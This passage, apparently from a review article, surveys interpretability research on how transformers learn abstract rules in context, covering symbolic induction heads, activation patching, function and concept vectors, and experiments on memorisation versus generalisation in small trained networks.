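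A second experiment avoids this problem. For each one-example prompt, Wessel made a ten-example prompt that ended with the same example and the same unfinished line. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads from the long prompt into the short one raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%. When the copied outputs came from the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, accuracy was 9%.

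Some of this improvement could come from copying the answer, because both prompts end in the same unfinished line and the retrieval heads carry the word itself. Copying only those heads raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that the model can't just be receiving the answer, because accuracy would then have reached 99%, as it does with ten examples. But an incomplete copy of the answer would also fall short of 99%. Wessel suggests another reason for the shortfall, which is that patching between ABA and ABB prompts finds only heads whose outputs differ between the two rules. A head that marks where each line begins does the same thing under both rules, so it would score zero even if the model depends on it heavily.

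The cleaner test copies only the symbolic induction heads, from a ten-example prompt that follows the same rule but has no words in common with the short prompt. The table shows accuracy on ABA puzzles with one example:

| Model | No patch | Patch from prompt with same words | Patch from prompt with different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
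| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, these heads seem to represent the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the words at all. When the words change, the patch keeps about two thirds of its effect in Gemma and about half in Qwen. So the representation is more abstract in some models than in others, even for a puzzle this simple.

### Supplying the rule without examples

Wessel also gave Gemma the unfinished line "box key ..." with no examples to indicate a rule. Gemma completed it with "box" only 1% of the time. After Wessel copied in the outputs of the symbolic induction and retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA prompt, Gemma answered "box" 56% of the time. With outputs from an ABB prompt instead, it answered "key" 73% of the time.

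A function vector worked even better. Wessel added up the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts and inserted the result while the model read the unfinished line. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also removed the nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. Removing the seven symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%, and made no difference for ABB. We would expect this if the vector encodes which role to retrieve and the retrieval heads find the word. But the vector had to be 25 times its natural size to have this effect. At its natural size, it raised accuracy only to 2%.

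Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a circuit that the model already has. In one sense this has to be true, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The more informative finding is that, at least in Gemma and Llama, largely the same heads perform the task after one example as after ten.

### Does the patch carry the rule?

Copying an attention head's output from one prompt to another can change the model's answer without transferring the rule it used. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied Qwen2.5-7B as it added and subtracted clock times. Removing a few heads made the model much worse at these questions. Restoring the most important head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, which is consistent with the head signaling which operation to perform. Copying its output from an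 addition question into a subtraction question made the addition answer more likely, by 1.21 nats. But a control patch between two questions that called for the same operation had an effect of 1.34 nats, so the head seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full test on about eight combinations of model and task, and none of the heads cleanly transferred an operation. Function vectors did transfer when the receiving prompt left the task open, but that is an easier test than overriding a task the prompt specifies.

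By this standard, Yang and colleagues' test is strong in one respect, since the patch has to override the rule in the receiving prompt. The two prompts also have the same answer, which rules out a simple transfer of the answer, but they share all their words. Wessel's test uses different words, but the receiving prompt either follows the same rule or has no examples, so the patch never has to override a conflicting rule. Neither study moved a conflicting rule between prompts with no words in common, which would be better evidence that these heads carry a fully abstract variable.

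### A variable or a column number?

A more basic limitation is that the puzzle can't distinguish a word's role from its position, because A is always the first word of the unfinished line and B is always the second. A model could detect that the third word of each example repeats the first, and then copy the first word of the unfinished line. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation.

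Yang and colleagues' results suggest that position is important. An ordinary induction head finds the token to copy by matching the token before it, so a symbolic version might match the previous role instead. To test this, the researchers used longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, in which the previous role and the position in the line can be told apart. The keys of the symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.73 with position and 0.29 with the previous role, and the queries had correlations of 0.63 and 0.33. These heads therefore seem to find the right column in the examples and then copy the role stored there.

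The account also depends on the model having linked "box" to A and "key" to B in the unfinished line. Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a marker to the residual stream at each word, as earlier work found for other tasks, but they did not test that for this task. A marker for the first and second positions would be enough to link them.

A column number still counts as an abstraction in the sense used here, because it is the same for "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun". The model also composes, since it uses the result of the comparison to choose a role and the role to choose a word. But this falls short of a variable in algebra, which keeps its value wherever it appears in an equation.

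Longer patterns provide some evidence of more general representations. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models four-word patterns, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", drawn from two vocabularies with no words in common. A classifier trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary also recognised them in the other, most accurately in the middle layers. The words themselves became harder to identify in those layers. This shows that the models encode the pattern in a form that carries over to new words, but not that they use it to answer.

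### Letter strings and word pairs

Yang and colleagues looked for the same three groups of heads in 12 other models. The eight from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect on the puzzle after ten examples and had all three groups. The four versions of GPT-2 did poorly. They had heads of the other two kinds, but few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Small networks that Li and Webb trained from scratch formed symbol abstraction heads but used a rotation of the residual stream in place of the other two groups.

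The researchers also tried tasks that copying can't solve. In one, Llama3-70B was given examples such as "i j k" changing to "i j l", and had to change "w x y" to "w x z". In another version, the first letter moved back one place in the alphabet, so that "j k l" became "i k l". With two examples, the model got 99.2% of the first kind right and 82.0% of the second.

Patching again showed that heads in early and middle layers handle the relation and heads in later layers handle the letters. A further step followed these retrieval heads, in the parts of each layer that process positions separately. The model seems to fetch "y" first and then turn it into "z". This is a clearer case of composition than the original puzzle, because the model performs a second operation on the letter it has retrieved.

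The third task used pairs of synonyms or antonyms. "Lazy" and "idle" are synonyms, while "energetic" and "idle" are antonyms, so the same answer can come from either relation. The model picked the right word over the one that the other relation required for 77.0% of synonyms and 88.4% of antonyms. The three stages appeared here too, but the strongest symbol abstraction heads for antonyms scored only about 0.06, roughly an eighth of the figure for the ABA puzzle. It is also less clear what the variable would be, because "antonym" is a relation between two words rather than a role that any word can fill.

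The importance of individual heads varied between tasks. Symbolic induction scores on the ABA puzzle correlated at 0.42 with those on letter strings, while symbol abstraction scores correlated at only 0.20. Within the word-pair task, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that were important for one relation tended not to be important for the other.

Llama3-70B therefore doesn't seem to have one general-purpose set of heads for handling variables. The tasks share the order of the steps, but this is weaker evidence, because any transformer that learns a task from examples has to extract something from them before using it at the end of the prompt. Wessel found a similar mixture in Gemma. The strongest symbolic induction head and the strongest retrieval head were the same for letter strings as for ABA and ABB, but the symbol abstraction heads differed.

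### The same pattern in pictures

Surface matching and abstraction can also compete within one model. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two pictures with the same made-up name, each containing three shapes in a pattern such as small, large, small. They then asked which of two new pictures also had that name. One repeated the pattern with new shapes, and the other reused the old shapes in a different pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the experiment measures whether a model tends to match pictures by pattern or by shape.

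Larger models were more likely to choose the shared pattern. The smallest Gemma-4 model did so 26% of the time and the largest every time. In the open models, early layers represented pictures as similar if they contained the same objects, and late layers if they had the same pattern. Patching individual heads could push the choice in either direction. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of matching happen in parallel, and that a direct answer depends on which is stronger at the output.

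Removing the heads that favoured the shared pattern also hurt models' performance on ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's series of grid puzzles, more than removing random heads did, so these heads are useful beyond the task that identified them. But models that wrote out their reasoning reached the pattern-based answer without relying on these heads. GPT-5.4-mini chose the shared pattern 32% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned step by step, though the researchers could examine heads only in open models, not in this one.

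*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a related division of labour in models that must track which features belong to which object. Some heads work out an index for the object's position, and others use that index to retrieve its features. This is the same kind of indirection as in the word puzzle, and here the pointer is explicitly a position.

### Letters with no fixed meaning

A harder test uses symbols that keep their meaning throughout a prompt but can change meaning in the next. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic of this kind in *In-Context Algebra*. Each problem uses one or more groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers on a clock face under addition. For every new sequence, the researchers assigned the elements random letters and wrote out facts such as "dc = c". The network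 therefore could not learn a fixed position on a circle for each letter, as the networks that added modulo 113 did for each number, and had to work out what the letters meant from how they combined.

The main network had four layers and trained on groups with up to ten elements. With enough facts in the prompt, it was almost always right, even when neither the final fact nor its reverse had appeared before. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups it had not seen in training. It did badly on random-looking operations that don't obey the laws of a group, which suggests it relied on those laws.

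To find out how, the researchers wrote prompts that a particular strategy could solve and simpler copying could not. The table gives the network's accuracy with 50 facts in the prompt:

| Strategy | What the prompt contains | Question and answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a fact | kc = f | kc = f | 100% |
| Reverse a fact | ck = f | kc = f | 98% |
| Recognise the identity, which leaves other elements unchanged | dc = c | dp = p | 99% |
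| Rule out other answers | pp = e, pf = a, pa = n, ae = p | pe = f | 97% |
| Chain facts together | ab = c, bd = e, cd = f | ae = f | 60% |

The fourth strategy is elimination, as in sudoku. Combining *p* with two different elements can't give the same result, so *pe* can't be *e*, *a* or *n*. It can't be *p* either, because *ae* is already *p*. Only *f* remains of the group's five letters, so *pe* must be *f*.

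Todd and colleagues looked for these strategies inside the network. For the identity, one head raised the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowered the score of the letter that earlier facts had shown to be the identity, leaving only the correct answer with a high score. When the researchers added a false fact that made a different letter look like the identity, the second head suppressed that letter instead. This head was responding to the letter's role in the prompt, which is much closer to a variable than a column number is.

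In the fourth strategy, one part of the network's activity represented which letters belonged to the group, and another represented which answers the facts had ruled out. The researchers copied the first part from one prompt to another and predicted the answer that the combined old and new information would give. The network gave that answer 99.8% of the time. But they had trained the edit to produce this result, and Quirke notes that such edits can work through a route the model doesn't normally use.

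The network also relied on cruder methods. A single head did most of the copying, and it would copy a false answer if the researchers inserted one. The network also applied reversed facts in groups where order matters, even though *ck* and *kc* can differ there. Copying a fact or its reverse was enough to answer about 80% of the training questions.

Chaining facts is the strategy that most clearly requires composition. In the table's example, *e* is *bd*, so *ae* is *a* combined with *bd*, which equals *ab* combined with *d*. Since *ab* is *c*, the answer is *cd*, which is *f*. The network learned chaining last and never learned it well, reaching accuracy of about 60% with 50 facts and 57% with 100. Training gave it little incentive to learn chaining, since only about 4% of the training questions still needed it after the other strategies were applied.

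## Do such circuits come from the data or the architecture?

Large language models may develop heads that work with roles instead of words because they learn from a huge variety of text, or because attention is central to their architecture. Retraining a large model many times to test this would cost too much, so Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles, changing the data or the architecture each time.

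Their standard network is a transformer with the design of the smallest GPT-2. Its input is five words, one example followed by an unfinished line, such as "cat dog cat box key". The researchers drew four different words at random for each puzzle and used both patterns equally often, so in the basic version no single word gives a clue to the answer.

To test whether a network uses the pattern, they replaced one pattern's average activity at the third word with the other's, in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which the network then gives the other pattern's answer ("key" in this example). If the flip rate is high, the same change works whatever the words are, so the network must represent the pattern separately from the words and use it to answer.

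### More examples, words and rules

Greater variety raised the flip rate in all four ways that Li and Webb tested:

| What they varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training puzzles | About 0% (200 puzzles) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 words), 5% (100 words) | Nearly 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
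| Share of words that always play the same role | About 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

The number of puzzles is the least informative of these, because the networks trained on few puzzles also failed the test. Their failure is unsurprising, since 200 puzzles contain at most 800 of the 10,000 words in that experiment's vocabulary, so most of the test words were new to the network.

Vocabulary size is more informative, because the network with 100 words solved new puzzles and still had a low flip rate. The number of possible word pairs may explain how. With 50 words, an example can use only 2,450 ordered pairs, and each appears in about 800 of the 2 million training puzzles, so a network could learn pair by pair which word had been repeated. With 500 words, each pair appears about eight times. With 10,000 words, most pairs never appear, so the only method that works is to compare the words.

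The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret, because the ten rules were patterns of five words, such as ABCBA, while the two rules were the usual patterns of three. Either the number of patterns or their length could have raised the flip rate.

### When words give away their roles

The most informative experiment let networks use word identity as a shortcut. In its most extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. If "cat" and "box" are always A, and "dog" and "key" are always B, a network can tell ABA from ABB by recognising the third word, without comparing it with the others.

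Networks trained this way had a flip rate close to zero, but an ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because they got nearly every ordinary puzzle right, just like networks trained without the shortcut. Li and Webb also tested them on puzzles with the roles reversed, such as "dog cat dog key box", where the answer is "key". Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, presumably because learning the usual role of every word takes longer than learning to compare words.

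It is less clear what the failing networks had learned. They may have classified "dog" as a B word, inferred the pattern ABB, and copied the second word of the unfinished line, "box". Or they may have correctly detected that the first word repeats, and then output the word that usually plays role A, which is also "box". A network that did the latter would represent the pattern, but its flip rate would be zero because Li and Webb measured the flip rate in this experiment on reversed puzzles. After the swap, it would output the usual B word, "key", whereas a flip requires "box".

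A network could pass the reversed test by relying on familiar roles twice. It would recognise "dog" as a B word and correctly answer with the other B word, "key". So a network that fails this test depends on familiar words somewhere, but one that passes may depend on them too.

When no words have a fixed role, this experiment is the ordinary puzzle with 100 words, but its flip rate was 98%, compared with 5% for the same puzzle in the vocabulary experiment. Li and Webb do not explain the difference. The networks in the experiment on roles had more training puzzles (5 million instead of 2 million), and the two measurements may also come from different stages of training, which matters a great deal with so few words.

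### A change that accuracy does not show

When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 words, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 words, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the puzzle reliably, and it needed about 6.5 times as much training before the flip rate rose. This resembles grokking, except that the network was already solving new puzzles before the change. No one could have told from its answers that it had switched to a more abstract method. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so something else must have caused the switch.

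A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, skipped the first stage. It took longer to solve the puzzle reliably, but its flip rate was already 96% when it first did. Li and Webb suggest that it didn't have the capacity for the less abstract solution. Song and Ye found something similar for modular division, where small networks often generalised without first memorising.

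### A rotation instead of later heads

Like Llama3-70B, the standard network has symbol abstraction heads, and Li and Webb found three of them in an early layer. But it applies the pattern to the unfinished line by a rotation, which happens at the last word of that line:

1. The early layers hold both words of the unfinished line, "box" and "key", in separate parts of the residual stream, one for role A and one for role B.
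2. If the pattern is ABA, the middle layers rotate the activity so that the A word moves to the part that determines the output. If the pattern is ABB, they leave the B word there.
3. The late layers turn that word into the answer.

To check this, Li and Webb trained a linear classifier to identify which of two words was the answer in ABA puzzles whose unfinished line was either "box key" or "key box". The answer always has role A in these puzzles, so the classifier could learn to detect either the role or the answer. They then tested it on ABB puzzles, where the answer has role B. The classifier always followed the role in the first five layers and the answer in the last five, with the change happening in the two layers between.

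These experiments reproduce only the first of the three stages found in large models. Li and Webb suspect that the other stages need more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this. The puzzle may also be too easy to require them. It gives only one example, always in the same place, so the network doesn't have to search several examples for the role it needs.

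### Is attention necessary?

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might lead it to treat words as symbols. One version had separate non-attention weights for each position, so what those weights learned at one position couldn't be used at another. Another used the same vector as query, key and value, which makes it harder to find a word by one property and copy a different one. A third replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small network that had to learn how to compare them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the first two versions had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

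They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention that receives all five words at once as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. The flip rate fell when the words themselves indicated their roles, as it did in transformers, and with a small vocabulary the perceptron also failed when the roles were reversed. The main difference was that the perceptron took about 40,000 steps to solve the puzzle, while the transformer took about 20,000.

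The flip test is less specific for a perceptron. A perceptron has no separate activity for the third word, so the researchers had to add the difference between the averages to its entire internal state. The result shows that the perceptron represents the pattern independently of the words, but it doesn't show where the pattern is represented or how the perceptron computes the answer.

Both kinds of network also learned to link people with their attributes, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the activity that marks the first pair with the activity that marks the second made both networks switch to the other attribute every time. When it was clear from the words themselves which were names and which were attributes, the swap changed the transformer's answer 44% of the time instead of 100%.

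*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) gives independent evidence that perceptrons can learn from examples in their input. The perceptrons fit a linear function almost as well as possible, but they failed when the input contained more than 64 examples. Attention may matter much more in a language model than in a five-word puzzle, because a language model has to handle thousands of words, and patterns that can begin anywhere.

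### Remembering labels or reading them

Some architectures fail at in-context learning even when the data favour it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave networks eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the label, or copy it from the context if the same character appeared there. To see which it did, they tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could get right only by using the context.

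Transformers relied more on the context when:

- a character often appeared several times in the same sequence;
- there were more kinds of character, so that each was rarer;
- a character could have different labels in different sequences.

The last of these resembles Li and Webb's experiment on roles. If a character always has the same label, the network can memorise that label, but if the label changes, the network has to get it from the context. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry everything forward in a single state, never did better than chance on new characters. So whether a transformer learns to use the context depends on the data, but the same data may not be enough for a different architecture.

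Even in a transformer, the ability may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on similar data for up to a hundred times longer. The networks learned to use the context and then gradually stopped, while their training loss kept falling. Including more kinds of character slowed the decline, and penalising large weights seemed to prevent it. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, and of the late change that Li and Webb found. The difference probably depends on what the networks can gain by memorising. The characters' labels never changed in training, so memorised labels were always right. In Li and Webb's basic puzzle, the rule always gives the correct answer, so memorising facts about words can't improve on it.

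Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that two-layer transformers replace the lost ability with a mixture of the two methods. The networks memorise which label goes with a character, find that label in the context, and copy it, even if it now follows a different character. The second-layer heads are the same induction heads as before, almost unchanged. The first-layer heads stop copying information from the previous position and attend to their own position instead. So a network can keep its induction heads but no longer use them to learn new labels from the context.

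The researchers also prevented the decline in the network's use of the context by making the picture in the context identical to the one in the question. In the original data, the two pictures showed the same character in different people's handwriting. An exact match makes reading the label from the context more reliable, which removes the advantage of memorising it.

### How much variety is enough?

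*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can learn new ones from examples in its context. Each task was a set of eight hidden weights, and the network had to predict a noisy weighted sum of eight numbers after seeing up to 15 examples. It could either memorise the training tasks and work out which one the examples came from, or use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for any weights.

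The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, further training on the same tasks made the network worse at new ones. With more tasks, further training made it better, and the network came closer to ridge regression even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. Weight decay lowered the number of tasks required. Making a small transformer larger raised it, presumably because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

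Variety here means more tasks of one kind. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that other researchers use the term to mean more kinds of task. Li and Webb's larger vocabularies are closer to adding tasks of one kind, while their additional rules are closer to adding new kinds of task, and these changes may have different effects.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They compare a memorising strategy, which stores every training task, with a general one, which works for any task of the same kind. In one of their experiments, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next colour. It can memorise the contents of every training urn and work out which one it is looking at, or it can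 simply count the colours so far. Their formula for the log odds that a network memorises is

*γN*¹⁻ᵅ × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

where *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much memorising reduces the training loss, and Δ*K* is a penalty for how much more complex memorising is. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how quickly the network learns from data.

At first *N* is small, so the penalty dominates and the network uses the general strategy. As *N* grows, the benefit of memorising can overtake the penalty. Suppose *α* is 0.5, *γ* × Δ*L* is 0.1 and Δ*K* is 10. The benefit then equals the penalty after 10,000 steps. If more tasks double the penalty to 20, this takes 40,000 steps. Doubling the penalty therefore quadruples the time until the network starts to favour memorising, so a modest increase in task variety can make the general strategy last much longer.

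This is the compression argument again, and as with the watermarked digits, more data of the same kind can favour the solution that works only on familiar cases. After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs very closely, explaining 97% of the variance on average in regression. They also correctly predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. But they considered only two strategies and estimated each one's complexity by compressing code for it, which may not reflect how hard the strategy is for a transformer to learn.

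Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drift slowly towards memorising even when there are many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that in that case further training only improves the general strategy. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how both could be right. They trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and varied how many sets of probabilities generated the sequences. The networks memorised the sets when there were few, but when there were more they learned a general strategy and later lost it. The general strategy lasted longer and longer as the number of sets approached a second threshold. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above this threshold it lasts indefinitely, because the network can't store that many sets. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*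 (2026) shows mathematically that in a simpler problem, the general solution also comes first and lasts longer when there are more tasks.

### Diverse but uneven data

Ordinary text has much of the variety that favours abstraction. Its vocabulary is large, most words are rare, and a rare word often reappears soon after its first use in a text. But some words are extremely common, and many nearly always play the same role. We should therefore expect a large model both to learn general rules and to memorise what familiar words usually do.

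Chan and colleagues found this combination when they made some characters much more common than others. When the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the network memorised the labels of the common characters and still used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern. When the frequencies were much more uneven, the network stopped using the context.

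Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for the same competition in BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. People can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word. To test whether BERT can too, they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors and checked whether a classifier could identify each word's role from the model's activity. Early in training it could, but by the end it was no better than chance. With real words in unusual places, as in "the happy is dog", the model relied more on the words' usual roles as training went on, and it began relying on memory sooner for common words than for rare ones. In a small artificial version of the task, networks didn't learn to use the context at all unless some words could play either role, which agrees well with Li and Webb.

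Copying also depends on how common the tokens are. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, had Pythia models complete repeated sequences of random tokens. Models with at least 410 million parameters did this almost perfectly with common tokens, but they did worse with rarer ones and learned to copy them later in training. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models are not running a symbolic algorithm that works for any token. The rule could instead be general, but the model may have poor vectors for tokens it has rarely seen, which would make them hard to match and copy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

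The training text also affects whether the copying circuit forms. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that, in language models trained from scratch, the formation of induction heads depended on how often pairs of neighbouring words recurred and how reliably the first word of a pair predicted the second. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer, where few pairs recur, never formed induction heads. Model size made no significant difference to when they appeared.

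Being larger could even make a model less likely to form abstract circuits if its data are not varied enough. Li and Webb's larger network started with a less abstract solution than the smaller one, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. But Minegishi and colleagues found that larger vision-language models were more likely to match pictures by pattern than by shape. Larger models often train on more data too, so comparing finished models can't show whether the size or the data made the difference.

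## Are the abstract representations the ones that produce the answer?

Li and Webb's flip rate is a single test of whether a network has an abstract representation and uses it. Studies of large models often test for these separately, so the two results may concern different parts of the model.

A classifier can find an abstract representation that the rest of the model doesn't use. A component can also contribute to the answer without being abstract, like the retrieval heads in Llama3-70B, which carry the word "box" itself. To show that a model uses an abstraction to produce its answer, researchers have to find a single representation that is abstract and also contributes to the answer.

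### One concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues applied both tests to the attention heads of two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals, and causes and effects, and presented each relation in three formats. The first is an open-ended English prompt that lists pairs such as "hot" and "cold" and leaves the last answer blank. The second is the same kind of prompt in French or Spanish. The third is multiple choice, where the prompt gives four words and the model has to answer with the letter of the right one.

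To find the heads that affect the answer, the researchers used the patching procedure for function vectors and averaged the results over all formats. To find abstract heads, they used representational similarity analysis on 1,050 prompts, scoring each head by how well the similarity of its outputs indicated that two prompts had the same concept, whatever their formats. They then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a vector they called a concept vector, the counterpart of a function vector.

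The two vectors come from largely different heads, although the heads are in similar layers. In all four models, the top five heads for each vector did not overlap. The top 100 for each shared between 6 and 39 heads, depending on the model, which is still more than expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 70B, they shared six, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two.

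Function vectors also changed with the format. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions were almost unrelated. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 (where 1 means the same direction), whatever the concept. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they kept some trace of the format, but they grouped mainly by concept. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters.

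A low similarity does not rule out a shared part, though. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles to each other. Two vectors with the same format but different concepts then have a similarity of 0.9, while two with the same concept but different formats have a similarity of only 0.1. A small shared concept part could therefore easily go unnoticed beside a large format part, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept would show up in the similarity scores. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the function vectors would help to reveal it.

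Their own patching results suggest that the function-vector heads carry information about the task that transfers between formats, at least in some directions. In Llama 3.1 70B, they copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. Copying from French prompts into English ones raised it by 0.41, but copying from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones had almost no effect. The most effective heads overlapped with the function-vector heads in every combination of formats, and never with the top concept-vector heads.

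### Steering a model towards antonyms

The researchers also tested what each vector makes a model do. They wrote ambiguous prompts with three pairs of English antonyms, then two translations from English to French, then a new word. A model usually continues with the translations. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the residual stream. The table shows which token gained most, with the gain in percentage points:

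| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts pushes the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts makes it start an answer like "(b)". The concept vector pushes it towards "sweet" in each case. In another version, the prompt mixes Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English, and concept vectors from English prompts push the model towards Spanish antonyms. Concept vectors seem to encode something like "give the antonym", while the language of the answer depends on the prompt.

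Concept vectors were usually weaker than in this example. When the formats matched, function vectors generally had larger effects. Concept vectors also did very little when the prompt contained no examples, so they could strengthen a task the prompt already suggested but could not introduce one. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so the experiment is better evidence of what these directions represent in the model than of how much they normally contribute.

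Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may either identify the task and pass that information to the function-vector heads, or serve as a backup that the model doesn't normally need. Patching one head at a time is a poor way to decide between these explanations, because a group of heads can matter even if no single head does, as Gao and Gao found with their reader heads. Removing all the concept heads at once, while the prompt contains good examples, would be a more direct test.

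### Are function vectors symbolic?

Yang and colleagues concluded that the symbolic induction heads in Llama3-70B are essentially its function-vector heads, mainly because the heads' scores on the two measures correlate at 0.82. They count processing as symbolic only if the representation stays the same when the content changes and points to the content rather than containing it. Opiełka and colleagues reply that concept vectors have both properties and function vectors do not.

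Much of this disagreement comes from what each group varied. Yang and colleagues changed the words but kept the layout of the prompt, while Opiełka and colleagues changed both. A vector that means "in this kind of list, give the first item" would be the same for any words, but it would have no obvious use in a multiple-choice question. The symbolic induction heads may well depend on layout in this way, since they seem to find the right column in the examples.

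The tasks also differ, so the single format can't explain everything. Finding an antonym requires knowing what the words mean, while copying the first item of a line does not. Even within one format, Yang and colleagues found that the heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms, so a result about one relation may not hold for another. A fair comparison would present the ABA rule as a list, as a multiple-choice question and as an ordinary sentence, and patch between them. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a modest reading of Yang and colleagues' claim, which is that function vectors can be abstract with respect to words but are much less so with respect to format, which is also part of an input's surface.

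### Does the class come before the word?

Another approach is to watch what a model learns first. If it learns how a class of words behaves before learning how the individual words differ, it seems unlikely to have built the class from memorised words.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for this in 450 versions of a small GPT-2 model saved during training. They compared 35 verbs like "give" and "sell" with 36 verbs like "go" and "walk". The next word is likely to be a person or group after "gave it to the" and a place after "walked to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between verbs.

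The two classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ from each other. In another comparison, between verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. In a control model that only counts which words occur near each verb, the differences between individual verbs came first. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. But it learned relative clauses, as in "the person that they spoke with", after about 950 steps for verbs like "speak" and 1,900 steps for verbs like "give", so it did not learn a single rule for all verbs at once.

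Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that a learner can show the same order without any abstractions. They simulated learners that keep a separate count for each verb and pass no information from one verb to another. Such a learner has no classes and can say nothing about a verb it has not met. It estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(*c* + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

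where *c* is how often that word has followed the verb, *n* is how many words the learner has seen after the verb, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000. The constant *k* determines how cautious the learner is. Before it has seen anything, every word has a probability of 0.001. If *k* is 0.01, a single sighting raises a word's probability to about 0.09. If *k* is 1, the same sighting raises it only to 0.002.

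The learners in these simulations were all pure memorisers. With *k* at 0.1 or below, individual differences came first in about 98 to 99% of simulations. At 0.5, individual differences and class separation came first about equally often. At 1, the classes separated first in 70% of simulations, and individual differences came first in 17%.

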